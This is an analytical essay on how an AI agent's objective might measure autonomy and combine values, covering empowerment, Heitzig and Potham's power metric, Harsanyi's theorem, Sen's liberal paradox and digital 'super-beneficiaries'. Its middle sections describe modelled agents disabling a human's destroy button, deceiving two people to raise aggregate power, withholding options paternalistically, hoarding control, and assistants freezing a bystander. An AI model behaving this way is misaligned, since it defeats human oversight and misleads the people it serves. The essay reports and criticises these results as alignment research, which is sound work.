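If autonomy means having options, the easiest measure is the number of options. Pattanaik and Xu (1990) showed in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice* that it is surprisingly hard to avoid. They considered rankings of sets of options by how much freedom of choice each set offers, and assumed three things:

- Any two sets with only one option each offer the same freedom, because neither offers a choice.
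- Having two different options offers more freedom than having only one of them.
- Adding the same new option to two sets never changes which of them offers more freedom.

The only ranking that satisfies all three assumptions is the one that counts the options. Pattanaik and Xu call this principle "naive", and an example shows why. The assumption about single options implies that a person who can travel only by train has as much freedom as a person who can travel only by blue bus. The assumption about adding options implies that they remain equally free if both can also take a red bus, so a choice between a train and a red bus offers as much freedom as a choice between a blue bus and a red bus. Most people would say that the choice with the train offers more freedom. The assumption about adding options is probably the one to give up, since how much freedom an option adds depends on what else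 is available.

An agent that maximised the count would exploit this by offering Ana buses in 10,000 shades, which is cheaper than building a railway. Neither would get her out of the valley if all the buses and trains ran to the same factory. Economists have since tried counting only the options that matter in some further sense, or measuring the range of options as well as their number. Range and number can conflict, so someone has to decide which has priority. Someone also has to decide which options matter, and that brings back the value judgements that counting was meant to avoid.

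### Measuring influence over what happens

In 2005, Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed a measure called empowerment, which looks at what a person's actions do. Their measure is a channel capacity, a term from information theory for the most information that can pass from one end of a channel to the other. Here the person's actions are at one end and the later state of the world is at the other:

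empowerment = the maximum, over ways of choosing actions, of the mutual information between action and later state

Mutual information is how much an observer who saw the later state would learn about which action the person took. Researchers measure it in bits, where one bit is a choice between two equally likely possibilities. If Ana has four doors that lead to different rooms, an observer can tell from her room which door she took, and her empowerment is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If all four doors lead to the same room, her empowerment is 0, although she still has four doors. If she has two buttons that work 90% of the time and have each other's effect the other 10%, her empowerment is about 0.53 bits.

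This is better than counting in at least one way, since actions that all have the same result no longer add anything. But it treats all differences between results alike. A prisoner with a dial that has 1,000 settings, each projecting a different pattern of dots onto his cell wall, has nearly 10 bits of empowerment, while somebody deciding whether to leave a marriage has 1 bit. An agent that maximised empowerment could leave the prisoner in his cell and give him a dial with more settings. He wouldn't even need to know what the settings do, because the measure depends on what his actions could bring about, not on whether he can bring about what he wants.

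### A measure based on goals

In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) try to repair this by counting the goals a person can reach. They wanted an objective that would preserve human power across a whole population without requiring the agent to guess what anybody wants.

A goal, in their framework, is a condition that the world might be in, such as one where Ana lives by the sea. For each person, goal and state of the world, they define a capability C:

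C = 1 if the goal already holds; otherwise C = γ × (the expected value of C one step later)

The discount factor γ is slightly less than 1, so C is the chance that the person will reach the goal, reduced for delay. If γ is 0.99 and Ana is certain to reach the sea in ten steps, C is about 0.90. The agent calculates C from a model of how Ana would behave if she had that goal. The model includes her mistakes and what she expects other people to do. The agent repeats the calculation for every goal she might have, and doesn't try to find out which one she has.

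It then combines these capabilities into her individual power, I, which is also in bits:

I = log₂ Σ over goals C^ζ

The exponent ζ (zeta) is greater than 1, which favours reliable outcomes over long shots. Heitzig and Potham suggest 2. They argue that a person with full control, who can bring about any one of k outcomes, has log₂ k bits, so a person with no control, who gets each outcome with probability 1/k, should have −log₂ k bits. Only ζ = 2 gives that result.

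Finally, the agent combines everybody's individual power into P, the power of the population at that moment:

P = −log₂ Σ over people 2^(−ξI)

The larger ξ (xi) is, the more P depends on the people with the least power. Another formula combines P over time and across possible futures. The agent chooses actions more often the higher they make the result, but it doesn't always choose the highest-scoring one, in case the measure leaves something out.

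The numbers in the table are illustrative. They were calculated from these formulas with ζ = 2 and ξ = 1, and don't come from the paper.

| Situation | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One person who can reach any of four goals for certain | log₂(4 × 1²) | I = 2 |
| One person with a 50% chance of reaching each of four goals | log₂(4 × 0.5²) | I = 0 |
| One person with 2 bits | −log₂(1/4) | P = 2 |
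| Two people with 2 bits each | −log₂(1/4 + 1/4) | P = 1 |
| One person with 4 bits and one with 0 | −log₂(1/16 + 1) | P ≈ −0.09 |

The example with four 50% chances leaves out the paper's requirement that every state of the world meet at least one possible goal. So everybody has at least one goal with a C of 1, and individual power can't fall below 0.

In each of the last two rows, two people have 4 bits between them, but P is much higher when they share the bits equally. An agent with this objective would therefore be reluctant to concentrate power in a few hands. C also runs from 0 to 1 for everyone, so it avoids the arbitrary personal scales that made it meaningless to add Alice's utilities to Bob's. Both are advantages over a plain sum of happiness.

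### Does the measure protect individuals?

Heitzig and Potham designed P to protect a person's last bit of choice. In an earlier paper, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), they chose ξ = 1 so that no gain to one other person could make up for taking away somebody's last binary choice. They compare this to minimal individual rights, an idea from social choice theory that also figures in Amartya Sen's "liberal paradox".

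With ξ = 1, though, gains to two other people can outweigh the loss of one person's last bit. Suppose three people have 1 bit each. The sum inside the logarithm is 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.5. If the agent takes one person's last bit and raises the other two to x bits, the sum becomes 1 + 2 × 2^(−x), which is less than 1.5 when x is above 2. A lower sum means a higher P, so the agent would take away one person's only remaining choice if doing so gave each of the others slightly more than four options instead of two.

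The 2026 paper gives the general rule that gains to k other people can't make up for one person losing their last bit of power if k is at most 2^ξ − 1. Designers could protect everyone by raising ξ. To protect one person's last bit against gains to everyone else on Earth, about eight billion people, they would need ξ to be about 33. But at that setting the agent cares about almost nobody except the least powerful person. If one person had 1 bit and everyone else had eight certain options, the agent would cut everyone else to five options if this raised the one person's power to 1.001 bits. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that some of their axioms might look extreme, especially on inequality, and defend them by appeal to minimal rights.

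No value of ξ gives the agent a side constraint, and the measure is a sophisticated version of what Nozick called a utilitarianism of rights. In the gang case, suppose all six people start with 1 bit and anyone locked up has 0. If the agent does nothing, five people are locked up and the sum is 5 + 2^(−ξ). If it locks up the sister, the sum is 1 + 5 × 2^(−ξ), which is lower for every ξ above zero, so the agent locks her up. Raising ξ increases the penalty for taking someone's last choice relative to the benefit to people who are better off, but not relative to the benefit of saving other people's last choices.

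The table also shows that P falls from 2 to 1 when a second person with 2 bits joins the first. Each additional person adds a positive amount to the sum, so P always falls, however well the newcomer's life goes. The paper avoids this problem by fixing the set of people in advance. If the set could vary, an agent would have a reason to prevent births, and perhaps to let people die if the dead dropped out of the calculation. Heitzig and Potham accept that problems of population ethics are likely to arise when their approach covers very large groups.

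### Which goals count?

The formula for I requires a list of possible goals, and the results depend heavily on how designers draw it up. If "live by the sea" is one goal, it adds at most 1 to Ana's sum. If designers list 1,000 beaches separately, those goals could add up to 1,000. Heitzig and Potham recognise that such choices could distort the measure, and suggest treating each possible state of the world as a goal. The result then depends on how finely the agent's model divides up the world, and the problem of the prisoner with the dial may return.

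Goals that don't exclude each other cause a different problem. Suppose Ana's list includes a tidy garden and a full fridge. If the agent tidies and shops while she sleeps, both goals have a C of 1, and she counts as having as much power as she would from a free choice between two careers, even though she chose neither outcome. In their 2025 paper, Heitzig and Potham recommend a list on which exactly one goal comes true in each possible future, which would prevent this. The 2026 version requires only that every state meet at least one goal.

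The measure also ignores what people care about. Suppose Ana wants only to look after her mother, which she can certainly do if she stays in the valley. If she can do nothing else there, her power is 0 bits. In a city from which she can't return, she could achieve any of 100 other goals, so her power would be about 6.6 bits. An agent that maximised her power would move her to the city. Heitzig and Potham would reply that real goals change and are hard to identify, and that an agent that acts on the wrong one may do more damage. That is a good reason for the agent to keep alternatives open, but a weaker reason to value her lifelong goal no more than one she will never have. As a middle course, they suggest that the agent weight each goal by how likely the person is to have it.

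### How would such an agent behave?

Heitzig and Potham analyse several small models of an agent and one or more people, and some of the results are encouraging. Their agent would limit the number of options it gives people, because people make more mistakes when they have more to choose from, whereas an agent that maximised channel capacity would give them as many as it could. The best number of options is about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1), where β is how reliably the person picks what they want. This is about six when β = 2 and ζ = 2. The agent would also label its buttons and commit to doing what the labels say, since people can't use an option if they don't know what it does.

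The agent would also sometimes ask for confirmation before obeying. Suppose a person wants one of two tasks done but gives the wrong order 10% of the time, and γ is 0.99. If the agent obeys at once, the person's capability C for either task is 0.99 × 0.9, or about 0.89. If the agent asks once and starts again whenever the two answers differ, C rises to about 0.96. Asking twice gives a slightly lower C than asking once, because it takes longer. The 2026 paper therefore concludes that the agent will ask once. The 2025 paper said twice because it left out the discount for the first round of questions. In either case the agent eventually obeys, because a person has no power if their orders never lead to anything.

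Heitzig and Potham's agent is less willing to be switched off. In their model, the person may have a pause button and a destroy button, and the agent can disable either. It usually disables only the destroy button, because being destroyed would end its help permanently. In one of their 2025 calculations, the person can reach 100 goals with the agent's help, and the agent expects a 1% chance at every step that the person will press any given available button. It disables both buttons only if the person could reach about one goal or fewer without it, and otherwise disables just the destroy button. If the chance that the person destroys it is instead 0.1%, it leaves both buttons working only if the person could reach at least 92 goals without it.

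This should worry designers who may need to destroy an agent that turns out to be faulty. In the model, the agent really is helping and each press is a random event, so the agent can't learn from a press whether it has made a mistake. An agent with a bad model of the world would also believe it was helping, and would disable the button for the same reason. The incentive to disable the button grows as people come to depend on the agent, which they probably will if it is useful. Heitzig and Potham propose making the agent assume it might break down or become corrupted at any time, which should at least discourage it from making people dependent.

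The agent can be paternalistic as well. One of the 2025 models includes a pill that puts whoever takes it into a permanent coma. Having the pill gives a person one more option, but taking it removes nearly all the others. If there are 100 reachable goals and the agent discounts the future by 1% a step, it hands over the pill only if the person's chance of taking it is below roughly one in a million at each step. Few people would object to withholding this pill, but the same arithmetic applies to anything that adds one option and carries a small risk of permanent incapacity, so the agent might also withhold a motorcycle.

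Heitzig and Potham also admit that the agent might deceive people. In a worked example from 2025, two people each choose whether to cooperate. If both do, each has a 75% chance of reaching her goal. If only one does, she has a one-in-three chance and the other is certain to succeed. If neither does, each has a one-in-six chance. Each person does best by doing the opposite of what she expects the other to do, so when their expectations are accurate, one is certain to succeed and the other has a one-in-three chance. If the agent convinces each that the other won't cooperate, both cooperate and each has a 75% chance. With ζ = 2 and ξ = 1, this deception raises P from about −3.3 to −1.8.

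Both people have been told a lie, and it has taken away a quarter of one person's chance of success. Heitzig and Potham write that the manipulation happens only when it increases aggregate human power, so it isn't clearly undesirable. That reply works only if their measure already includes everything that matters about autonomy, and anyone who values self-government will think it leaves something out. They also suggest penalising the agent for gaps between what people believe about each other and what is true. This might fix the example, but designers would have to add it as a separate value and weigh it against power.

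The agent may also become more powerful than the people it serves without aiming to. Suppose it opens boxes of ten switches, each controlling some part of the world, and people can read the labels on only four switches in each box. The agent increases their power fastest by giving them those four, keeping the other six and opening the next box. After 100 boxes, people have 400 switches and the agent has 600. Heitzig and Potham think it debatable whether this is a problem, since human power has grown too. The imbalance would matter a great deal if the agent ever started pursuing a different goal.

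### Tests in small simulated worlds

In their 2025 paper, Heitzig and Potham tested an earlier version of the measure in a gridworld, a simulated floor divided into squares. A simulated human wanted to reach a square behind a locked door that it couldn't open. The robot didn't know which square the human wanted to reach. Its training rewarded it only for increasing the human's power, with every open square as a possible goal. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way.

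The experiment shows that a robot can learn a useful sequence of actions without knowing the person's goal. But it included only one human, so it couldn't test how the measure divides power between people. The robot also had no way to deceive anyone or disable an off switch. Heitzig and Potham call for thorough independent attempts to find faults with the approach, and for tests in large environments with real people.

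In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) studied what happens to people whom an assistant's objective leaves out. They simulated three characters in a five-by-five grid: a user, an assistant that helps the user, and a bystander with goals of her own. They measured empowerment as the mutual information between a character's actions and her position three steps later, without the maximisation in Klyubin's version. Some assistants learned to maximise the user's empowerment, and others to infer the user's goal and help with it. Neither kind gave any weight to the bystander. Yang and colleagues generated 100 layouts for each of four sets of abilities and recorded how often the bystander ended up with less empowerment than she had when the assistant moved at random.

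| What the assistant can do | Layouts where the bystander loses, if it maximises the user's empowerment | Layouts where the bystander loses, if it infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The lower figures are less alarming than they look. Yang and colleagues count any drop in empowerment, however small, so an assistant that was as likely to help bystanders as to harm them could score around 50%. The 96% figure is much harder to dismiss. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inferring assistant treated the bystander's movements as interference with the user's goal, and that freezing her was an easy way to stop it. The empowerment maximiser had less reason to freeze her, because it assumed she would move at random when it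 calculated the user's prospects. That assumption is an accident of how Yang and colleagues estimated empowerment, so it would be unwise to rely on it to protect bystanders.

In the layouts where the bystander lost the most, one assistant pushed boxes towards her goal, couldn't pull them back, and then stood on the goal for the rest of the episode. Another assistant used boxes to build a narrow passage and stayed in it. In a layout where the bystander started out trapped in a corner, the assistant left her there because letting her out did nothing for the user. None of these assistants had any preference for harming her.

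Yang and colleagues tried the natural fix, which is to maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. In 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, the new one increased her empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. It also reached fewer of the user's goals. Yang and colleagues weighted the two people equally, but say there is no ground truth about whom to prioritise. They add that an assistant with many bystanders would need to know what each one can do, which may be unrealistic.

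## Why does a weighted sum of these values not solve the problem?

Yang and colleagues gave the bystander's empowerment the same weight as the user's. Designers who add up happiness, pain relief and autonomy must likewise choose a weight for every value and every person. They might hope for a proof that adding is right and a way to find the correct weights. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi supplied something close to such a proof.

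### What Harsanyi proved

Harsanyi published the argument in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, state its assumptions in terms of what is good for people:

- For each person, the ranking of uncertain prospects by how good they are for that person satisfies the axioms of expected utility.
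- The moral ranking of prospects, by how good they are overall, satisfies the same axioms.
- If one prospect is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall. If it is also better for someone, it is better overall. This is the ex ante Pareto principle, where "ex ante" means before anybody knows how a gamble turns out.

It follows that the moral ranking is a weighted sum of individual utilities, with a positive weight for each person:

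V = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ

The proof for two people starts with V(a, b), the moral value of an outcome that gives Alice a utility of a and Bob a utility of b, with V(0, 0) set to zero. Suppose one coin flip leads to (a, b) on heads and (0, 0) on tails, and another leads to (a, 0) on heads and (0, b) on tails. Alice's expected utility is a/2 either way, and Bob's is b/2. By the Pareto principle, the flips are therefore equally good, so V(a, b) = V(a, 0) + V(0, b). When a choice affects only Alice, the moral ranking has to agree with hers, so V(a, 0) equals a times some constant, which is Alice's weight.

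*Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* applies this to AI. (CEV, or coherent extrapolated volition, is Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should do what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly.) It argues that an AI that combines people's preferences in any way other than a weighted sum may make a choice that is bad for every one of them. Suppose an AI maximises the utility of whoever ends up worst off. It can give Alice and Bob 0.4 each, or flip a coin that gives one of them 1 and the other 0. Both prefer the flip, which has an expected utility of 0.5 for each. The AI gives them 0.4 each instead, because the flip always leaves one of them with 0.

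An egalitarian can defend the AI here, since equality may be worth a small sacrifice by everyone. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, mentions this as a principled reason to reject the Pareto principle for gambles. The second assumption is also open to doubt. If Alice and Bob both need the only dose of a medicine, tossing a coin for it seems fairer than giving it to Alice. But if it is equally good for either of them to have the dose, a moral ranking that satisfies the axioms cannot rate the toss higher than giving the dose to Alice.

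The economist Amartya Sen raised a different objection, which applies even if the assumptions are granted. The utilities come from rankings of risky prospects, and may not be proportional to well-being. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk give the example of a utility equal to the square root of well-being. Two people with 5 units of well-being each then have a total utility of about 4.5, while one person with 10 and another with 0 have about 3.2, although total well-being is 10 in both cases. So Harsanyi's theorem is compatible with giving priority to people who are badly off. Classical utilitarianism requires the further assumption that risking all of one's well-being on an even chance of doubling it is exactly as good as keeping it, which few people would accept at first sight.

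Greaves defends Harsanyi by arguing that "twice as much well-being" had no settled meaning before decision theory, so Harsanyi was free to give it one. She may well be right, but this doesn't help designers who have already built a happiness meter, because the meter has its own scale. If a guaranteed reading of 5 is better than an even chance of 0 or 10, then the sum of the readings is not the sum that Harsanyi defended.

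### From people to values

Harsanyi added across people, but the designers also want to add across happiness, pain relief and autonomy. They could try the same proof with values in place of people. The coin-flip step would then require two gambles to be equally good. One gives an even chance of a life with both happiness and autonomy or a life with neither. The other gives an even chance of a happy life without autonomy or an autonomous life without happiness.

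A weighted sum makes a unit of autonomy count for the same amount whatever else the person has. Many people would reject that. Happiness might be worth more to someone who chose how to live, and somebody in constant misery may have little use for a wide choice of careers. If values interact like this, no set of weights is right. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk raise a similar worry about measuring well-being by trading one good against another, because that method assumes each good contributes independently.

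### Why the agent picks only one value

Suppose the values don't interact after all. The agent has 100 units of resources, and each unit yields 3 of happiness, 2 of pain relief or 1 of autonomy. If it spends h, p and a units on them, it maximises

U = 3h × (weight on happiness) + 2p × (weight on pain relief) + a × (weight on autonomy), where h + p + a = 100

When every weight is 1, each unit of resources adds 3 to U if the agent spends it on happiness and less if it spends it on anything else. This is as true of the hundredth unit as of the first, so the agent spends all 100 on happiness and U is 300. The designers see that nobody has any autonomy and raise its weight to 2, then to 2.9, but the agent's spending doesn't change. At 3.1, the agent moves all 100 units to autonomy and U is 310. It stops producing happiness and still spends nothing on pain relief.

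Economists call this a corner solution. No choice of weights makes the agent prefer a balance. Even when the weight on autonomy is exactly 3, every split between happiness and autonomy scores 300, so the agent has no reason to pick an even one.

New technology can reverse the result, as a new weight can. If the agent is spending everything on autonomy and discovers how to get 3.2 units of happiness from a unit of resources, it moves all its resources back to happiness. *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (Eckersley, 2019) gives a related example about weighing total well-being against average well-being. A weighting that looks sensible for today's population could make the average irrelevant in practice once technology allowed a much larger population.

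Governments that trade values off at fixed rates rarely end up putting everything into one value, because each extra pound spent on it achieves less. The first million pounds for pain relief buys morphine for people in agony, and the hundredth million buys much less relief. Diminishing returns would restrain a weak agent too. But a very capable agent may find a method that works as well the billionth time as the first, such as building tiny contented minds, and diminishing returns would then no longer restrain it.

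### Diminishing returns

Designers can build the falling yields into the objective by applying a curve to each amount before adding, so that each extra unit of a value counts for less than the last. With square roots, for example, the agent maximises √(3h) + √(2p) + √a. The table shows how it would divide its 100 units under several such rules, with equal weights and the same yields as before.

| What the agent maximises | Happiness | Pain relief | Autonomy |
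|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the amounts | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum of the amounts to the power 0.9 | 97 | 3 | almost 0 |
| Sum of their square roots | 50 | 33 | 17 |
| Sum of their logarithms | 33 | 33 | 33 |
| Minus the sum of 1/amount | 25 | 31 | 44 |
| The smallest of the three amounts | 18 | 27 | 55 |

Curved rules therefore keep the agent from pursuing one value alone. But every rule between the first and the last gives diminishing returns, and under those rules autonomy's share ranges from almost nothing to 44%. To choose between them, the designers have to decide how much happiness people should give up for a little more autonomy when they have plenty of one and not much of the other. They had hoped a formula would settle that ethical question. Eckersley considers several non-linear combinations, including a smoothed version of the rule in the last row, and finds that all of them "contain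 a version of the exchange rate problem".

The curves also don't improve the quality of what the agent produces. An agent that devotes half its resources to happiness, instead of all of them, still uses that half to make whatever meets the definition of happiness with the fewest resources.

### Choosing the units

The table also depends on the units. If someone measures autonomy in units a hundred times smaller, so that one unit of resources yields 100 of them, autonomy's share under square roots rises from 17% to 95%, though nobody's life or values have changed. Logarithms avoid this, since a change of unit only adds a constant to the score. But with logarithms the score falls without limit as any amount approaches zero, so the agent would sacrifice nearly all happiness to stop autonomy reaching zero. Its choices therefore depend heavily on what the designers count as zero.

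Gustafsson and Kowalczyk survey several ways to put different aspects of a person's life on one scale. Health economists ask how long a person would have to live in one state for it to be as good as a year in another. If two years with chronic pain are as good as one healthy year, a year with chronic pain counts as half. But this assumes that an extra year is worth the same however long the person has already lived. Measuring pleasure by hormone levels or the firing rates of neurons assumes that the same change in the body always makes the same difference to well-being. Each method gives the designers a number only if they accept an assumption about value.

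Comparisons between people are even harder. Kenneth Arrow, who founded modern social choice theory, thought they were meaningless, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*. Most people make them anyway, for instance when they give up a seat to somebody on crutches. Ng defends them in *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* and suggests using the smallest increase in happiness that a person can notice as the unit. If Alice can tell apart 200 levels of happiness between misery and bliss and Bob can tell apart 100, Alice's rise from misery to bliss counts for twice as much as Bob's. A hedonist might accept that, but it is a strange result for anyone who thought people should count equally, and it would lead an agent to favour people who notice finer differences in their happiness.

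If the agent tries to treat people more equally by scoring each person's outcomes from 0 for their worst possible to 1 for their best, a person's ordinary interests count for less when their range of possible outcomes widens. Suppose closing a library would lower Bob's score by 0.4 and raise Alice's by 0.3, so the agent keeps it open. Then somebody discovers a drug that would make Bob far happier than anything before, and his range doubles. Closing the library would now lower his score by only 0.2, so the agent closes it, even if Bob never takes the drug.

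Some comparisons may have no answer. Eckersley thinks a person who can't choose between two outcomes is sometimes torn between objectives that nobody can trade off, rather than finding the outcomes equally good. In *Harsanyi’s Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences*, Danan, Gajdos and Tallon extend Harsanyi's result to people and societies that can't rank every pair of options, and get a set of aggregation rules instead of a single one. In the example with 100 units, designers might say only that the weight on autonomy lies between 1 and 5. An agent could then be sure that more of everything is better, but it couldn't rank all happiness against all autonomy. It would still need some way to proceed. Eckersley lists options such as doing nothing, asking a human or choosing at random, and considers none of them ideal.

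### Sen's liberal paradox

Even with perfect units, autonomy would still conflict with the assumption that Harsanyi's theorem relies on most, which is that unanimous preferences should be respected. Sen (1970), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, proved that no rule for ranking outcomes can always respect unanimous preferences and also give at least two people a minimal amount of personal liberty. He imagines two men, Prude and Lewd, and a single copy of a racy novel. Either Prude reads it, Lewd reads it, or neither does.

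| | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
| Lewd | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

Prude would hate the book, but he would rather read it himself than let Lewd enjoy it. Lewd would like to read it, but he would rather have Prude read it.

Sen takes liberty to mean that each man decides what he himself reads. Lewd would rather read the book than have nobody read it, so "Lewd reads it" ranks above "nobody reads it". Prude would rather nobody read it than read it himself, so "nobody reads it" ranks above "Prude reads it". But both men prefer "Prude reads it" to "Lewd reads it", so respect for unanimity means ranking them in that order. The ranking is therefore circular, and every outcome is worse than one of the others.

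A weighted sum never ranks outcomes in a circle, so it has to override somebody's liberty. Suppose each man's utility is 3 for his first choice and 0 for his last, and the second choice is worth 2 to Prude and 1 to Lewd. With equal weights, "Prude reads it" scores 5, "nobody reads it" scores 3 and "Lewd reads it" scores 1, so the agent makes Prude read a book he can't stand. If Prude counts four times as much, the scores are 11, 12 and 1, and the agent takes the book away from Lewd. Only "Lewd reads it" respects both men's liberty, but no positive weights will select it, because both men prefer "Prude reads it".

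Designers could add a large bonus for letting people decide what they read, and the agent would then let Lewd have the book. But it would be rejecting an available outcome that both men prefer. If what is good for people is what they prefer, the agent's choice violates the Pareto principle, and the designers can no longer use Harsanyi's theorem to justify their sum. *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* (2000) discusses the same conflict in law, where economists normally assume that any reasonable measure of social welfare obeys the Pareto principle.

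### Ways out of the paradox

The two men could agree that Prude will read the book, as they do in a version of the story that *Lewd and Prude* (2009) quotes. If they agree freely, nobody's liberty seems to suffer. But once Prude is alone with the book, he would rather not read it, so somebody has to watch him to make sure he does. And an agent that predicts the deal and imposes it hasn't obtained anybody's agreement.

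Another reply is to ignore preferences about other people's private lives. If only Lewd's wish to read and Prude's wish not to read count, Lewd reads the book. That seems right in this case, but the designers would have to tell the agent which preferences to ignore. A father's wish that his adult son should stop drinking is also about somebody else's life, but it isn't obvious that the agent should ignore it.

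Saari and Petron (2006), in *Negative Externalities and Sen's Liberalism Theorem*, would limit the liberty instead. One of their solutions lets a person decide only if the choice doesn't impose "strong negative externalities", meaning serious harm, on others. They think Sen's circles show when one person's choices cause difficulties for someone else. That fits the story, because Lewd replaces Prude's favourite outcome with the one Prude likes least if he picks up the book. But this rule is a worrying way to protect autonomy, because people have often been most upset by other people's religion and sex lives, where liberty matters most.

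Nozick and others reject Sen's definition of liberty because they think rights determine what people may do and have nothing to do with ranking outcomes. Pattanaik and Xu (2006), in *Conceptions of Individual Rights and Freedom in Welfare Economics*, support this with an example of two people who each own a white shirt and a blue shirt. The first mostly wants to match, and the second wants to differ. Neither knows what the other prefers, so each picks the shirt whose worst possible result is least bad, and both choose white. The second person would have preferred to wear blue while the first wore white, so on Sen's definition this can count as a violation of his right to choose, even though he chose his own shirt and nobody interfered.

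This is probably the best reply, since it captures what people usually mean by a right. It also brings back the difficulty with side constraints, because an agent that ranks outcomes by a sum has no place for a rule about who decides. Pattanaik and Xu raise a further difficulty with the example of an employer who may fire a Muslim worker for poor work but not for her religion. A list of permitted actions captures this right only if it also refers to motives. And even if everyone acts within their rights, the result can be one that everyone likes less than another. Left alone, Lewd reads the book and Prude doesn't, although both would prefer that Prude read it and Lewd didn't.

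### What the list leaves out

Happiness, pain relief and autonomy might still not be everything that matters, even if the designers settled the weights, curves, units and rights. In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky imagines a mind that has almost all human values but lacks boredom, the desire not to do the same thing over and over. It might find the best possible experience and replay it until the end of time. Each moment would get the highest possible score, but most people would think that nearly everything worth having was gone.

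Boredom also shows how values interact, since the worth of an experience depends on whether the person has had it before. A curve on total happiness doesn't help, because it only changes how many resources the agent devotes to happiness, and the easiest way to produce happiness may still be to repeat the same moment. Designers could reduce the score for repeats, but then they would have to define a repeat. If a new colour of wallpaper makes an experience count as new, the agent will keep changing the wallpaper, much as it offered Ana buses in 10,000 shades.

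An intelligent agent need not get bored. It can try new things to find better ones without valuing novelty for its own sake. It might try a million experiences, estimate which is best and repeat that one for ever, exploring again only if it expected to find something better.

Yudkowsky thinks there are many such values. In *Fake Utility Functions* he argues that a parent's love for a child and a child's love for a parent are separate drives, and that people derive neither from a deeper principle. Designers who replace these drives with a short formula will have to patch it endlessly, because it doesn't contain whatever produces people's objections to it. Muehlhauser and Helm offer some evidence from moral philosophy, where each new theory seems to meet its own counterexamples. This is suggestive, but a defender of one of those theories may accept the supposedly unacceptable result and think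 the intuition against it is mistaken.

Yudkowsky claims that more than one possible omission would be fatal, not that every omission would be. A list that left out a liking for symmetrical gardens, for example, might still produce a wonderful world. The harm from an omission also depends on whether the missing value competes for the same resources as the listed ones, which a later theorem about omitted attributes makes precise.

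Katja Grace questions how fragile value is in *But exactly how complex and fragile?* (2019), where she compares it to human faces. Faces are complicated too, and small changes can make one look horribly wrong, but machine learning produces convincing faces without anyone writing down what a face is. This is a good reason not to infer from the failure of short lists that machines can't acquire human values, but the short lists still fail. Producing a typical face also differs from searching for whatever scores highest on a face detector, and a maximiser does the second.

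A commenter on *Fake Utility Functions* objected that an AI might manage with only a rough idea of human values. Employees usually have a sloppy idea of what their boss wants, and they get by because they ask when they are unsure. This seems right for an agent that is uncertain about its goal and wants to correct it. But an agent that maximises a fixed sum has no uncertainty about it, so it has no reason to ask whether boredom should have been on the list.

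Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill argue in *No Easy Eutopia* (2025) that, on most plausible moral views, only a narrow range of futures achieves most of the value that was possible. They think even a world that looks like a utopia by ordinary standards could miss nearly all of it. Part of their case is that the value of a future may depend on many factors that multiply together. If a future gets 90% of the way on each of ten factors, the product is only about 35%, and if any factor is zero, so is the product. The average of the same ten factors would be 90%, and would still be 81% if one of them fell to zero. How narrow the range is therefore depends heavily on whether the values multiply or add.

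## Why would an aggregate favour replacing people?

No matter how the designers combine happiness, pain relief and autonomy, the formula gives a high score to any being that has plenty of them, and humans may need more resources than other beings to reach the same score. Suppose a loaf of bread adds 1 unit of welfare if a hungry person eats it and 100 units if some other creature does. An agent that maximises total welfare gives the loaf to the creature. If the creature never gets full, it also gets every later loaf, and the person starves.

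Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* describes a "utility monster", a creature that always gains far more from a sacrifice than others lose. Utilitarianism seems to require sacrificing everyone to it, which Nozick considered an objection to the theory. Derek Parfit found it hard to imagine a life millions of times better than the best human life, but he pointed out that a large enough population has the same effect. If a million creatures each gain slightly more than a person loses, their combined gain can outweigh that person's loss just as easily as one monster's can.

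### Why digital minds might get more from less

Nozick's monster was a thought experiment, but Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, argue that engineers may eventually build something like it. They use the name "super-beneficiary" for a being that turns resources into welfare far more efficiently than a human does, partly because "monster" is an insulting name for someone who may one day exist. They suggest nine ways a digital mind, meaning one that runs on a computer, could do this.

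Several of the reasons concern resources and numbers. A computer can copy an adult digital mind almost at once, and the copy doesn't need a house or a doctor. If the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, it would support 120 times as much life. A digital mind might also think thousands of times faster than a brain, fitting thousands of years of experience into one calendar year.

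Digital minds might also have better lives than humans. Boredom and tolerance wear down human pleasures, but designers could leave them out. Human pleasures may also be weaker than human pains, because a few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances of reproducing, while no single meal improves them nearly as much. Designers could try to build minds whose pleasures are as intense as the worst pains. If welfare consists in satisfied preferences, they could build a mind whose only preference is that at least fourteen stars exist. They might also try to give it stronger preferences than any human has, though it is less clear what this would mean, because von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem leaves the scale of each individual's utilities arbitrary. If welfare includes friendship, knowledge and achievement, a digital mind could have more of each than any human.

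Human minds are also probably the wrong size to produce the most welfare from a given amount of resources. If welfare grows more slowly than resource use as minds get bigger, vast numbers of tiny minds produce the most, whereas a few giant minds do if it grows faster. Human-sized minds are best only if welfare per unit of resources happens to peak at around our size.

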